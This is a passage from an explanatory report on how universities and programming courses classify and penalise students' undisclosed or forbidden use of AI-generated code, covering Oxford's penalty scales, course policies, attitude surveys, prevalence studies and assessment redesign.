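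**Permitted but undisclosed use.** If the lecturer allows AI and doesn't ask for a declaration, a student who says nothing misleads nobody, because the marker knows that a model may have written some of the code. If the lecturer allows AI on condition that students declare it, a missing declaration implies that the student didn't use it. A vague declaration can also mislead. "I used AI for help" is true of a student who used it to correct one line and of a student who used it to generate the entire program. Lemley and Ouellette object to simple disclosure rules in academic writing on similar grounds. Submitting every prompt would remove the ambiguity, but Earp and colleagues warn that a day's work can produce hundreds of prompts, and that people may work less freely when someone will inspect the record. A short note saying which parts the model wrote and what the student changed would tell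 the marker most of what she needs to know.

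## Which offence university rules name

Universities have classified handing in AI-generated code as plagiarism, cheating, contract cheating, falsification or general academic dishonesty. An accused student faces the offence defined in her own university's rules. That classification can determine whether a disclosure note protects her, whether her intentions matter and how severe the penalty is.

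### Plagiarism without a human author

An archived student-conduct rule in the Washington Administrative Code defines plagiarism as presenting the information, ideas or phrasing "of another person" as one's own without proper acknowledgement. A student charged under such a definition could argue, like the students Kreuder describes, that a model is not a person. Universities have closed this gap in several ways.

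The University of Leicester added machine-generated material to its definition of plagiarism. Leicester Students' Union's *Step-by-step Guide to Allegations of Plagiarism, Collusion and Cheating* sets out the rule, which requires acknowledgement both for material that someone else "authored" and for material "generated by a platform". The listed materials include code. Because the rule distinguishes "authored" from "generated", a panel can find plagiarism without deciding whether a model can be an author. American Military University's *Update to Student Code of Conduct for Generative AI Tools* similarly lists "content generated by an Artificial Intelligence provider" beside other people's writings.

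Other universities kept the existing definition and declared that it covers AI output. *Academic Integrity and Artificial Intelligence*, from Northwestern's Weinberg College, forbids students to present "the work of others, including work generated by artificial intelligence" as their own. This rule stipulates that AI output is the work of others, which Kreuder's students deny. A university is entitled to give a word a wider meaning in its rules than it has in ordinary speech, provided students can find out about that meaning.

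A definition of plagiarism can also leave out whose work was copied. Adelphi University's *Integrity violations and definitions Spring 2025* (2025) defines plagiarism as submitting any material that is not "the student's own original work" without proper acknowledgement, so a finding of plagiarism doesn't require identifying an author, human or otherwise. Given that definition, the university is oddly tentative about AI, adding only that material from many AI tools "may fall under this heading".

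The computer science school at Acadia University in Canada is more definite and treats AI-generated work as plagiarism unless the syllabus or the assignment instructions specifically allow it. Acadia University's *Academic Integrity Policy* starts from a traditional definition of plagiarism, presenting "the ideas or words of another" as one's own, and applies it to programming. Students commit an offence if they submit code they did not write, including code from websites and from tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

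Acadia's exception depends on permission and does not mention acknowledgement, much like the clause on code generators in Cosma and Joy's definition. Auburn University's *Violations General Information*, by contrast, lists using "course-approved AI output without appropriate acknowledgement or documentation" as an example of plagiarism. If a lecturer allows Copilot and a student uses it without saying so, she is within the exception at Acadia but has plagiarised under Auburn's rules.

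### Help from another person

Stanford's Honor Code forbids "unpermitted academic aid", so the rule concerns what kind of help the student received rather than who wrote the work. According to *Academic Honesty and Stanford's Honor Code*, the university treats generative AI, including code generators, "analogously to assistance from another person". Students may not use it to substantially complete an assignment, for example by entering the questions. Instructors can set a stricter or looser rule for their own courses.

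This approach lets a university reuse rules that students already know. If students may discuss an algorithm with a friend but not take the friend's code, they may also discuss it with a model but not take the model's code. Stanford University's *CS106A and the Honor Code* bars students who retake the programming course from reusing earlier work done with help from "another person or generative AI". Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that Princeton has applied its ban on outside tutors to both human tutors and AI bots.

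California Polytechnic State University's *Rationales for Updates to Academic Integrity Policy* proposes counting AI help as help from another person only where the instructor has given no direction. The university hopes such cases will be rare, because a separate resolution requires every syllabus to include a policy on AI. Students would have to disclose AI use in all cases, though each instructor would decide how.

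The comparison with a human helper works less well for partial help. A friend who explains a loop seldom writes the rest of the program too, whereas a model will if asked. Stanford's word "substantially" clearly covers a student who pastes in the whole assignment, but unless the instructor has said more, it is unclear whether it covers one who writes five functions and has a model write the sixth.

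The University of Georgia also compares AI to a person, but the resulting charge is much more serious. Under its *Prohibited Conduct*, a student who has "someone or a computer program" do the work on her behalf, paid or not, commits contract cheating. Unauthorised assistance is listed separately and means help without the instructor's prior approval. A student who gets a model to write her program and a student who gets it to explain an error message could therefore face different charges, even if neither had permission. This distinction is sensible. The word "contract" fits the first case poorly because nobody made a contract, but Georgia had already dropped payment from the definition for human helpers.

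### False claims of authorship

Fordham University's *Standards of Academic Integrity* lists AI use under falsification, which it defines as making false statements that mislead others. Its examples include falsifying an excuse for missing a test, manipulating data and using AI "to complete an assignment claimed to be one's own". Of these labels, falsification fits the deception account best because it requires no wronged author and does not cover a student who openly names the model.

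Other universities describe similar conduct under a different heading. John Jay College's *Definitions and Examples of Academic Dishonesty* counts it as cheating to submit content from another person or an AI system "as solely your own work". The word "solely" covers a student who wrote half of a program and did not disclose that the rest came from elsewhere. The University of Notre Dame's *Generative AI + Academic Integrity update (January 2024)* uses the single term "academic dishonesty" for presenting as one's own any work one did not produce, including work "generated or materially modified by AI". This seems to include a student's own program after a model has extensively reworked it.

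Princeton goes furthest in separating AI from plagiarism. *Princeton University AI Policy* (2026), compiled by Trinka, a vendor of academic-integrity software, quotes the university's rule that generative AI "is not a source, since its output is not produced by a person". Some students use this point as a defence, but it fails at Princeton because the rules list four violations that do not depend on AI being a source: copying the output directly, representing it as one's own even after rewording it, exceeding the instructor's limits, and failing to disclose the use.

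For the same reason, students whose instructor permits AI must disclose its use "rather than cite or acknowledge" it, since it is an algorithm and not a source. A citation helps readers find a source, but a marker cannot look up the answer a model gave one student. Disclosure instead shows the marker how the student made the work. In Princeton's template, students name the tool, give their purpose in using it, and state that they have reviewed the work and kept records. The distinction between disclosing and citing is easy to miss. Trinka tells students in its summary that they must "disclose and cite" AI help, which contradicts the rule further down the same page.

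Universities disagree on this point. Dartmouth's *Guidelines on using Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for Coursework* gives a practical reason against ordinary citation, that AI applications "are not stable, reproducible sources", but expects students to use their discipline's citation method if the instructor gives no instructions. Montclair State University tells students to cite an AI tool whenever they paraphrase, quote or incorporate its work. In a program, a comment naming the tool and the functions it wrote would give the marker the same information under all three policies, but a student who changes universities could still use the wrong form.

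The Princeton Department of Economics' *Generative AI Policy for Junior Independent Work and Senior Theses* (2026) encourages responsible use of AI and tells students that they remain "the sole author" of their work, responsible for all errors, including coding mistakes. Because the department allows AI to help with technical tasks, "author" here means the person who answers for the work, as it does in publishers' rules, and not necessarily the person who wrote every line.

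A university can also write a separate policy for AI. Yeshiva University's *Undergraduate Artificial Intelligence in Teaching and Learning Policy* (2026) covers three undergraduate colleges and aims to welcome AI "where it serves learning" and set limits where it would substitute for learning. Its purpose differs from that of a plagiarism rule, because AI can substitute for learning even when the student fully discloses using it.

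### National guidance

National bodies have not necessarily settled what to call the offence. In Malaysia, the Ministry of Higher Education told parliament in December 2026 that it may be academic misconduct to submit AI-generated content as one's own work or to rely on AI so heavily that it displaces the student's own effort and thinking, according to Astro Awani's *Kebergantungan berlebihan pada AI boleh jadi salah laku akademik* ("Over-reliance on AI may be academic misconduct"). The country has national guidelines on generative AI in higher education, but each institution decides what use to permit and how students must declare it.

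Treating over-reliance on AI as misconduct is unusual. A student could have permission to use AI, declare it honestly and still rely on it too much. Most teachers would respond by lowering the mark, and a panel would probably struggle to say where reliance became excessive unless the assignment had set a limit. Ireland's QQI, by contrast, defines misconduct through unfair advantage, which is broad enough to include forbidden AI use without naming a particular offence.

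In India, Basu (2026) argues in *When AI becomes part of academic work, what counts as cheating?* that the answer depends on the task, the course rules and how much of the work the student hands over to AI. Basu contrasts asking AI to find an error in code with submitting a program that the student cannot explain. Being unable to explain a program is a sign that the student did not do the work, but it is a poor definition of the offence, because a capable student could generate a program against the rules and still explain it.

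### Oxford's overlapping charges

The University of Oxford's *Student Disciplinary Procedure (Academic Cases)* (2026), revised on 1 September, lists the same conduct under more than one heading. It reproduces the university's Code of Discipline, which is part of a statute, and adds guidance on applying it. In these rules, "examination" includes coursework that counts towards a degree, so the rules cover programming assignments as well as timed papers.

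Oxford's code deals with AI twice. One clause forbids students to cheat or act dishonestly to gain an unfair advantage, and gives "unauthorised use of artificial intelligence" as an example. The next forbids plagiarism, which it defines as presenting work "from another source" as one's own, or incorporating such work without full acknowledgement. Its examples include unacknowledged use of "material generated by artificial intelligence". Because the definition says "source" where older ones say "person", it is no defence to argue that a model is not a person.

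The guidance lists unauthorised use of AI among "specific forms of plagiarism", next to collusion and contract cheating, although the code gives it as an example of cheating. It then defines the offence as presenting work that AI produced "wholly, or in part" as one's own, and refers to tools that generate "graphics, artwork, code or any other material". Up to this point, the offence is a false claim about who did the work.

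The last sentence of the definition depends instead on whether the student had permission. Using AI without authorisation while preparing assessed work is misconduct "even if the student amends the AI output". The sentence also covers help that leaves little trace in the finished file. A student who asks a model how to structure a program and then writes every line herself has used AI in preparing the work. If the assignment forbids that, it is misconduct even if she renames the variables or rewrites the functions.

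Using AI-generated code could also count as contract cheating, which the University of Oxford defines as using services from a third party where the rules do not permit such input, with or without payment. Its examples of third parties include "web-based companies", which, read literally, covers companies that sell access to a model. A narrower reading is better, because the other examples are essay mills, file-sharing sites, friends and relatives, and the separate AI clause would be almost redundant if every use of a commercial model were contract cheating. The narrower reading is also much more lenient, since Oxford puts contract cheating of any form in its most serious category.

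### When acknowledgement is enough

Universities differ most clearly over students who break only one of the two conditions, permission and disclosure. A student might use AI on an assignment that forbids it but say so in her file, or have permission to use it but not mention that she did.

| Rule | Forbidden, but acknowledged | Allowed, but not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Acadia University, computer science | Plagiarism | Within the exception for permitted use |
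| Auburn University | Outside the example about AI output | Plagiarism |
| Leicester, as its Leicester Students' Union guide gives it | Not plagiarism, though it may be another offence | Plagiarism |
| Princeton, as Trinka quotes it | A violation, for exceeding the instructor's limits | A violation, for failing to disclose |
| University of Oxford | Unauthorised use of AI | Plagiarism under the code, but apparently exempt under the guidance |

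Acadia's entry in the first column is the harshest. Under its wording, the student has committed plagiarism even though she told the marker exactly who wrote the code. Cosma and Joy would call her conduct a breach of assignment regulations instead. The school may treat her more gently in practice, but its policy does not guarantee it.

Oxford's entry in the second column reflects a conflict between its code and its guidance. The code treats unacknowledged AI material as plagiarism without mentioning permission. The guidance makes an exception where the use of AI "has received prior authorisation", for example as an adjustment for a disabled student, but doesn't specify whether an authorised student must still acknowledge the material. The code ought to prevail because it is the statute, and it is safer for an authorised student to acknowledge the use.

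Acknowledgement also does not guarantee marks, since the marker may have nothing of the student's own to assess. University of Oxford rules already treat students' reuse of their own assessed work this way. Examiners disregard the reused passages even if the student acknowledges them, which may lead to a lower mark or a fail.

### Whether intent matters

A student who forgets to mention that an editor's autocompletion supplied a whole function could face a plagiarism charge at Adelphi University, where the presence of the material is enough to support the charge without proof of intent. Leicester's rule allows a similar result, since failing to acknowledge sources may be misconduct even if it was an "unintentional error". The students' union still advises accused students to explain what happened and make clear that a mistake was unintentional, which makes sense because the panel also has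 to choose a sanction.

The University of Oxford's guidance is less clear about the role of intent. It describes "intentional or reckless plagiarism" as a disciplinary offence, which suggests that an innocent oversight is not one. Yet a lack of intent to deceive "should not be considered a mitigating factor", because students are expected to follow the guidance they have. Evidence of deliberate deception may make the penalty heavier.

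The penalty table does not quite follow that principle. It sorts cases of unauthorised AI use largely by the evidence that the student meant to deceive or sought an advantage, and weak evidence leads to a lower category. It sorts plagiarism cases mainly by how much of the work is affected and how central those passages are. The choice of offence therefore changes which facts matter most.

### Ninety generated lines out of 300

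In a hypothetical case, a student submits a 300-line program for an assignment that forbids AI and does not disclose that a model wrote 90 of the lines (30%).

The University of Oxford has four categories of breach, with category 4 the most serious, and a "category 0" for poor academic practice, which examiners handle without disciplinary proceedings. Plagiarism typically falls into category 1 if it affects less than 20% of the work, category 2 if it affects up to 40%, category 3 up to 60%, and category 4 above that. A student who plagiarised 30% of a submission would normally be in category 2. They would get zero for the submission and could resubmit, perhaps with a cap on the new mark.

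If the same 90 lines are treated as unauthorised use of AI, they fall into category 2 only if there is weak or no evidence that the student sought an unfair advantage. Category 3 applies to any such use if there is reasonable evidence that she sought an "academic advantage". She might still receive zero and a chance to resubmit, because the penalties for the two categories overlap. But under category 3 a panel could also lower her degree classification, and Oxford's general description of the category includes suspension for up to 12 months and fines of more than £1,000.

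Changing the number of generated lines brings out how differently the two scales behave:

| Generated lines out of 300 | Plagiarism | Unauthorised use, weak evidence of seeking an advantage | Unauthorised use, reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (5%) | Category 0 or 1 | Category 1 | Category 3 |
| 90 (30%) | Category 2 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| 200 (67%) | Category 4 | Category 2 | Category 3 |

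Unauthorised use can be a far more serious charge than plagiarism for 15 lines of code, but plagiarism is the more serious charge for 200 lines, unless the use was "very substantial" and there is strong evidence that the student sought an advantage. In that case, unauthorised use also reaches category 4. These categories are all starting points that panels can depart from, and 15 lines could count as major plagiarism because of their importance if they contain the one algorithm the assignment was meant to test.

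The phrase "academic advantage" is a weak point in the table. Nearly everyone who has a model write part of a graded program hopes for a better mark or less work. If that hope counts as seeking academic advantage, almost every case belongs in category 3, and the lower entries for unauthorised use cover almost none. Those entries make sense only if a panel requires something more, such as an attempt to hide the use, or accepts that some students honestly misunderstood what the assignment allowed.

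Examiners must first decide whether to refer the case. The University of Oxford's criteria for this decision fit generated code rather badly. If the material in question makes up no more than about 10% of the work, or 30 lines here, that suggests poor academic practice, for which examiners can deduct at most 10% of the marks. So does the use of a web source "with no clear owner", while material that is clearly the original author's intellectual property favours referral. These criteria reflect the credit account of plagiarism. Generated code usually has no clear owner, so they favour leniency even when the student has misled the marker about the central part of the task. However, relying heavily on one source favours referral, and a student who took everything from one model has arguably done so.

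The label can also affect a later case. A second incident of minor or significant plagiarism falls into category 3. Because the same conduct has two names, a student whose first offence was recorded as unauthorised use might argue that her next one was a first incident of plagiarism. The argument is not strong, since Oxford's guidance calls unauthorised use a form of plagiarism.

### What counts as 30% of the work

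The example assumed that someone could count the generated lines. Suppose the student rewrote 45 of the 90 generated lines before handing in the program, and the total stayed at 300. The share is 45 ÷ 300 = 15%, which suggests category 1, if only the unchanged lines count, but it is still 30% if every line that began as model output counts.

The choice of total matters just as much. Say the lecturer supplied 100 of the 300 lines as starter code. The student was responsible for only 200, so the 90 generated lines make up 45% of what she was supposed to write, which suggests category 3. Depending on the method of counting, the same program can fall into any of the first three categories:

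| Method of counting | Share | Usual category as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|
| Generated lines left unchanged, out of the whole file | 45 ÷ 300 = 15% | 1 |
| All lines that began as model output, out of the whole file | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% | 2 |
| All lines that began as model output, leaving out starter code | 90 ÷ 200 = 45% | 3 |

The University of Oxford does not prescribe a method for calculating the percentage of work affected. Its AI clause covers amended output as misconduct but doesn't specify how much of that output to count. The table refers to the share of the work that is "affected", which more naturally includes rewritten lines. Leaving out starter code also seems right, because students aren't assessed on it. Including rewritten lines and leaving out starter code both raise the percentage.

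Line counts are a crude measure because a programmer can spread one calculation over six lines or write it in one. A model can also produce 100 lines of routine input checking in less time than a student needs to think of the ten lines that solve the problem. If a model supplies the design for a program and the student types the code herself, the generated share of the text is zero. Percentage limits were easier to apply to copied paragraphs, which an examiner could highlight to see how much of the page was left. Oxford's alternative criterion, how central the material is to the purpose of the assessment, suits programs better. It would be fairer to begin with the skills the assignment tests and ask which of them the model exercised, using the percentage only as a rough check.

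### One broad offence or several

A single offence has several advantages. Students can understand a rule against presenting work they did not do as their own, and a panel does not have to decide whether a model is a source, a tool or a ghostwriter. No student escapes a penalty because the university charged the wrong offence, and the penalty cannot rise from category 1 to category 3 because an examiner wrote "unauthorised use" instead of "plagiarism". Notre Dame's wording has these advantages, and because it concerns work that a student represents as her own, it does not label a student dishonest if she discloses her use of AI.

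Separate offences more accurately describe what the student did. A student who openly ignores a ban has disobeyed an instruction, while one who hides a permitted use may have misled the marker. If the university records both as "plagiarism" or both as "academic dishonesty", anyone who later reads the record will get a false impression of the first student. Students can also learn from a precise charge whether they need to check the rules or disclose their use next time.

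They also produce better statistics. At Princeton, a student committee found students responsible for "unauthorized use" of outside material in in-person exams in seven cases between 2015 and 2020, and in 14 between 2020 and 2025. Cipriano (2025), in *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, notes that the category includes generative AI, but it also includes other material, so these figures don't show how much of the increase AI caused. The university's figures for work outside the exam room are more informative. In 2023–24, 10 of 42 reported academic infractions involved illicit AI use on take-home assignments.

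Two offences with one scale of penalties would probably work better. One would cover using AI in a way the assignment forbids. The other would cover misleading the marker about who or what did the work, whether the help came from a model, a classmate or a freelancer. A student who did both would face both charges, but the panel would set a single penalty based on how much of the assessed skill she handed over and whether she hid it. Universities could still call the second offence "plagiarism", as long as their definition does not require a human author. A charge of forbidden use is only as clear as the assignment's instructions, which most of these universities leave to the lecturer.

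## How programming courses draw the line

Since July, the University of Minnesota's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes* (2026) has required every syllabus to include a statement on AI, but each instructor decides whether to allow its use. A student taking two programming courses in the same term can therefore face opposite rules.

Pomona College (2026) began piloting a four-tier scale across its computer science courses this fall to make such differences clearer. Tier 0 forbids AI, tier 1 leaves the limits to the syllabus, tier 2 allows any use with attribution, and tier 3 allows any use without requiring attribution. The college treats AI-generated text and images as the student's own work only in tier 3 courses. The rule does not mention code, but a program is presumably a kind of text. If so, the same generated program could count as a student's own work in one course and violate the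 honor policy in another.

### The main kinds of course rule

A full ban can cover more than generated solutions. For a foundational programming course, UT Austin's *CS314 Pledge on AI use and Understanding of Assignment Requirements* also forbids using AI for debugging, test code and experiments. Assignment grades stay at zero until the student signs the pledge. Students may still ask AI about concepts, study for exams with it, and have it analyse their own programs after the deadline. The suggested penalty for a breach is a zero on the assignment and a course grade at least one letter lower.

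The pledge also gives an automatic zero to code with certain features, such as lambdas (short functions without names) or a complex technique that the student neither learned in class nor explains. The instructor can apply this rule without having to prove that a model wrote the program, which is difficult. But a student who learned about lambdas from a book and used one would also get a zero.

For a fall 2025 course, Swarthmore College's *Academic Integrity and AI* bans generative AI as "unauthorized collaboration with an outside source". This treats AI use as close to collusion, although *The Robots are Here* argues that a student cannot collude with a model. Chemeketa Community College's *Using AI Appropriately* justifies its ban as a way to protect students' long-term skills from short-term temptation, such as when an assignment is due and the student has to leave for work in an hour.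 It warns that even asking AI for a solution to see how it works removes much of the learning, like studying a walkthrough before playing a game for the first time.

Harvard's introductory course, CS50, supplies its own AI assistant and bans others. The draft *Syllabus* for summer 2026 allows students to use the CS50 Duck but not ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or any other outside software that suggests answers or lines of code. According to CS50's documentation, the Duck is meant to provide something close to one-to-one help at any hour. Supplying one assistant can also give all students the same help and let teachers limit how much of a solution it reveals. Students may not use even the Duck on the short forms that accompany each problem set, which test whether they can apply the lectures.

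Some courses let students use AI freely if they disclose it. In tier 2, Pomona College tells students to credit AI that played a significant role as they would credit a lab partner who co-authored a publication. The comparison is awkward because publishers do not accept AI tools as authors, but it shows students how prominent the credit should be. Courses that restrict AI use may also require disclosure. Bethel University's *AI Use Policy for CSC 102, Fall 2026* (2026) requires students in a beginners' course to disclose how much AI they used and what it did, and bars them from having it write their code.

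Other courses set limits for each assignment. Kansas State University's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* uses the colours of a traffic light:

- **Red** work develops or assesses the student's skills, and AI is off limits.
- **Yellow** work allows limited help with citations, but most of it must be the student's own and none of it can be direct AI output.
- **Green** work allows students to submit AI output directly, with citations, so that they learn to complete a task with AI and check the result.

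In a fall 2026 programming course, Sul Ross State University (2026) labels some assignments "no-AI" and requires students to disclose any AI use on the others. Students write their programs in Colab, an online editor with a built-in AI assistant, and must turn the assistant off for the no-AI work. The labels let a teacher protect particular skills without banning AI all term, but students have to check the label on each assignment. *From Caution to Adoption* (Sabourin, 2026) describes a small private university that extended this approach to all subjects, with a third label for assignments that require AI.

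A course can also leave AI use on programs unrestricted and test students separately. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' course at Utah State University that did this in fall 2025. Students could generate any program they liked, but they had to explain it to a teaching assistant and take two supervised exams. EECS 183 (2026), an introductory course at the University of Michigan, teaches students to evaluate, debug and improve generated code, and also includes two exams.

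### Code as evidence and code as a product

Lecturers in beginners' programming courses set exercises to give students practice and to find out whether they can write the programs themselves. *CSC-207 Broader GenAI Policy* (Eliott, 2026) gives both reasons for limiting outside help in a course at Grinnell College: students learn by doing, and teachers need to assess their progress accurately. Brigham Young University (BYU) wants to reduce "effort outsourcing" in a course on the fundamentals of computer systems, and compares the restriction to learning multiplication before using a calculator.

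*Revisiting Software Engineering Education in the Era of Large Language Models* (Değerli, 2026) describes traditional programming coursework as treating the finished program as a proxy for the student's understanding. Değerli notes that this proxy was imperfect before AI and that language models weaken it further, because students can now submit polished code they barely understand.

An advanced software project is different if its purpose is to build something that works, because the student has to decide what to build, divide up the work, choose a design and find out whether the result is reliable. She may show more skill by directing a model well than by typing routine code. Chemeketa Community College points out that experienced programmers can leave routine code to AI and concentrate on choosing problems and checking solutions, but that beginners lack the experience to judge what the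 AI gives them.

The purpose of the work matters more than the level of the course. In spring 2025, an advanced graphics course at RPI, an engineering university in New York State, banned AI on homework but let students use it on the final project if they acknowledged it. This is reasonable if the homework tests particular graphics techniques and the project tests whether students can combine them. A project meant to show that students can write a compiler by hand would need a stricter rule, however advanced the course.

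### What students and teachers count as cheating

Students seem to judge AI use mainly by how much AI-generated code ends up in the submission. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (Harrington, Zlotnikova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 students at the University of Toronto Scarborough and 48 at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea about eight scenarios in which a beginner called Alice uses AI on a programming assignment. Students rated on a five-point scale whether she had acted unethically and whether she would have broken their institution's rules. The amount of generated code she submitted accounted for about five times as much variation in the ethical ratings as the stage at which she used AI, and over ten times as much as the understanding she showed.

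The scenario labels make this result less certain. In one scenario labeled as having a high amount of AI code, Alice copies only five lines. In another, she finds solutions online, uses AI to identify the one that works, and copies it, so AI may have written none of the code. Students may have been objecting to copying in general.

The Canadian students were stricter. Their average rating for unethical conduct was 2.6, compared with 1.78 among the Korean students. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so neither group leaned towards condemning Alice. Both universities left AI rules to the instructor. Harrington and colleagues attribute the gap largely to culture, but the Korean students were also further along in their degrees and took different kinds of course, and the two groups may use rating scales differently.

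Payne, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Same Rules, Mixed Messages*, put the same scenarios to students, teaching assistants and instructors at Georgia Tech in fall 2024. Respondents classed each one as serious cheating, trivial cheating or not cheating. The table gives the share who chose "not cheating" in four of the 13 scenarios:

| Conduct | Students (538) | Teaching assistants (22) | Instructors (6) |
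|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a classmate's code to help find an error | 76.0% | 86.4% | 5 of 6 |
| Giving ChatGPT one's own code to debug | 33.6% | 59.1% | 2 of 6 |
| Asking ChatGPT to explain a concept, then using a little of its code | 43.7% | 59.1% | 1 of 6 |
| Using an algorithm from a permitted website without citing it | 27.9% | 50.0% | 4 of 6 |

Three of the six instructors called each of the two ChatGPT cases serious cheating. Only 19.0% of students said the same of the debugging case and 8.0% of the other case. Only one teaching assistant did so in each case. A student who asks a teaching assistant whether she may debug with ChatGPT could therefore get a more lenient answer than her instructor would give. The scenarios did not specify whether the assignment allowed ChatGPT, so respondents may have assumed different rules.

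Nearly three-quarters of students called the uncited algorithm cheating of some kind, compared with two of the six instructors. This case is the closest of the four to traditional plagiarism, since the student had permission and omitted only the credit. Perhaps students care more about citation and instructors care more about who did the work, but six instructors are far too few to establish that. Neither study included a direct question about whether the conduct was plagiarism.

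Teachers worry about students' skills as well as their honesty. Terroso and Pinto (2025), in *The Influence of GenAI on the Evaluation of Computer Programming Students*, surveyed 31 programming teachers at 12 Portuguese institutions. They found that 84% were concerned about students lacking basic skills, 32% about unfairness between students who use AI and those who do not, and 29% about the difficulty of detecting AI use. The teachers were almost evenly divided on whether AI's effect on learning was negative, positive or neither.

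In *On the Role and Impact of GenAI Tools in Software Engineering Education* (2025), a survey at two institutions, 52% of students worried that some students would gain an unfair advantage from AI. One participant defined misconduct as doing none of the work and submitting copied code "without even checking". By that definition, it would not be misconduct to have a model write everything and then test it carefully.

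### How common hidden use is

No reliable figure exists for how many students submit AI-generated code without disclosing it. The most direct estimate here comes from *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (Delphino, 2025), a pilot study of a class of about 120 in Georgia Tech's online master's programme in computer science. Of the 49 students who gave valid answers to an anonymous survey, 28% admitted using AI to generate code for a programming assignment when the professor did not allow it, and 22% knew another student who had done so.

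Fewer than half the class gave valid answers, and those who did may differ from the rest. About 14 students admitted forbidden use. Even if everyone who answered told the truth, the share of the whole class that had broken the rules could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the others had, to 71%, if all of them had. Delphino designed the study mainly to find out whether students would answer such questions, and warns against treating the class as representative of computing students.

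The survey asked whether students had ever used AI without permission, which Delphino calls "AI plagiarism", and not whether they had disclosed it. A student who did so once and told the professor would therefore count, but one who hid a permitted use would not. The one student who agreed to an interview had admitted forbidden use in the survey, but said they had not disclosed it mostly "because there was no policy", so at least one admission may have involved an assignment with no rule against AI. Most of those who admitted forbidden use had asked AI to fix bugs, which many teachers would treat more leniently than generating a whole program. The answers probably date from around early 2024, before coding agents could do as much as they can now.

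Teachers' impressions are less direct evidence. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 51% of instructors believed that many or almost all students used AI in ways they would not approve of. At UT Austin, the CS314 instructor reports in the course pledge that cheating has risen from 2–3% of students to more than 10% in the past several years, and he blames AI. He does not explain there how he counted cases. If he counted only students he caught, the figure depends on how hard he looked as well as how many cheated.

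The Utah State course banned AI in 2024 and allowed it in 2025, and a plug-in recorded students' edits in both years. Fowles and colleagues found that pasted text made up 61.0% of the characters students entered under the ban and 68.1% once AI was allowed. They counted any single edit that added more than two characters as pasted, which would include students moving their own code around, so the 61.0% does not show that many students ignored the ban. The rise is consistent with greater AI use, but neither percentage measures how much of the code came from a model.

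### Rules that nobody can enforce

If teachers cannot tell who has used AI, a ban may mainly burden the students who obey it. They spend longer on each assignment and may still get lower marks than classmates who secretly use a model. The size of this disadvantage depends heavily on how much the assignments count. Suppose forbidden help raises a student's homework marks by 10 points out of 100. Her final mark rises by 6 points if homework is 60% of the course grade, as problem sets are in CS50, but by only 1 point if homework is 10%.

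Defenders of bans can reply that rules guide people even when nobody is checking. In the survey at two institutions, 59% of students said they would not use AI when unsure whether it was acceptable, even if other students were using it. These students would probably follow a clear rule. But they would also be the ones to lose marks if their classmates ignored it, so the finding also supports the objection.

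A rule also defines the offence. Without one, a student who had a model write her program could reasonably say that nobody had told her not to, and a charge of unauthorised assistance would be hard to support. Defining the offence can help students who regret what they did. In CS50, a student who admits a breach within 72 hours may get a failing grade for the work, but the course will not refer a first case for further disciplinary action.

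Bans are easiest to defend where unsupervised work carries few marks and mainly provides practice. UT Austin says its assignments are worth few points but are where much of the learning happens. A student who breaks the ban in such a course gains little and loses practice she will need for the exam. Where take-home programs decide most of the grade, a teacher who cannot enforce a ban has a stronger reason to change the assessment.

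### Supervised exams and oral explanation

In the Portuguese survey, 68% of teachers had already changed how they assess students, partially or significantly, because of AI. Those who had made significant changes tended to use oral assessments or written tests, set more complex projects and forbid AI during assessment. Teachers who explicitly allowed AI were more likely to ask students to submit their prompts or reflect on how they had used it.

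The Utah State course let students use AI freely and took marks off if they could not explain their code, so the teacher did not have to establish who wrote it. Each of the 96 students had a 15-minute interview within 48 hours of every weekly deadline. A teaching assistant asked how the program worked and why the student had made particular choices, then had the student run it on set test cases. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark and the program for 30%, and a student who missed the interview got zero for the whole assignment.

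The interviews took about 24 hours of staff time a week, or a little over two hours for each of the 11 teaching assistants, not counting preparation. The instructor made time for them by cancelling one of the three weekly classes and having students watch recorded lectures at home. Larger courses would need more staff and a way to keep marking consistent between interviewers.

Exam results did not change significantly. The two supervised exams were identical in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Average scores on the first exam were about 2% higher in 2025 than in either earlier year. On the second, the 2025 average was almost level with 2023 and 1.8% above 2024. Fowles and colleagues present the 2% difference as an improvement in their introduction, but it could easily be chance. The more useful finding is that scores did not clearly fall after the course allowed AI. The comparison does not isolate the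 effect of the interviews, however, because the teaching format changed at the same time.

The exams also left out an important skill, writing a program from an empty file. They used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions on topics such as Python syntax and tracing what code does. Students could do well on these, and explain their homework convincingly, without being able to write a program themselves. A course that aims to teach that skill needs to watch students do it, for example in a supervised exam where they write and run code.

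Students' views of the new assessments are mixed. At Utah State, 90% agreed that the interviews motivated them to understand their code better, and 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying too much on AI. But in the Georgia Tech pilot survey, students did not consider it fair to give exams more weight or bring back paper exams, and preferred more creative assignments. Their reluctance is understandable, since a timed exam can penalise a capable programmer who works slowly or panics.

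Değerli proposes that teachers assess whether students can explain, justify and test the work they submit, regardless of who or what produced it. He describes the proposal as theoretical and says it still needs testing. Oral questioning would be an ordinary part of the mark, though it can also provide evidence in a misconduct case.

Supervision works less well for large programs. A two-hour exam cannot show how a student organises several thousand lines of code over a month, and an interview can cover only parts of that code. Many courses also still give substantial credit for smaller programs written at home. CS50's software-proctored test counts for 15% of the grade and its problem sets for 60%, so most of the grade depends on code that students write unsupervised.

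## How copy detectors compare programs

In courses where take-home programs still earn much of the credit, lecturers want to know whether students wrote them independently. A class of n students produces n(n − 1)/2 pairs of programs, so a lecturer with 200 students would have 19,900 pairs to compare by hand, which would take more than eight working weeks at one minute each. Copy detectors compare the pairs automatically and report those that are unusually alike.

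The earliest detectors reduced each program to a few totals, such as its number of operators (symbols like + and =), and flagged programs with similar totals as suspicious. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002), in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, object that totals throw away too much information about a program's structure. Two programs can each contain three loops and twelve assignments but have nothing else in common. Later detectors therefore also compare the order of a program's elements.

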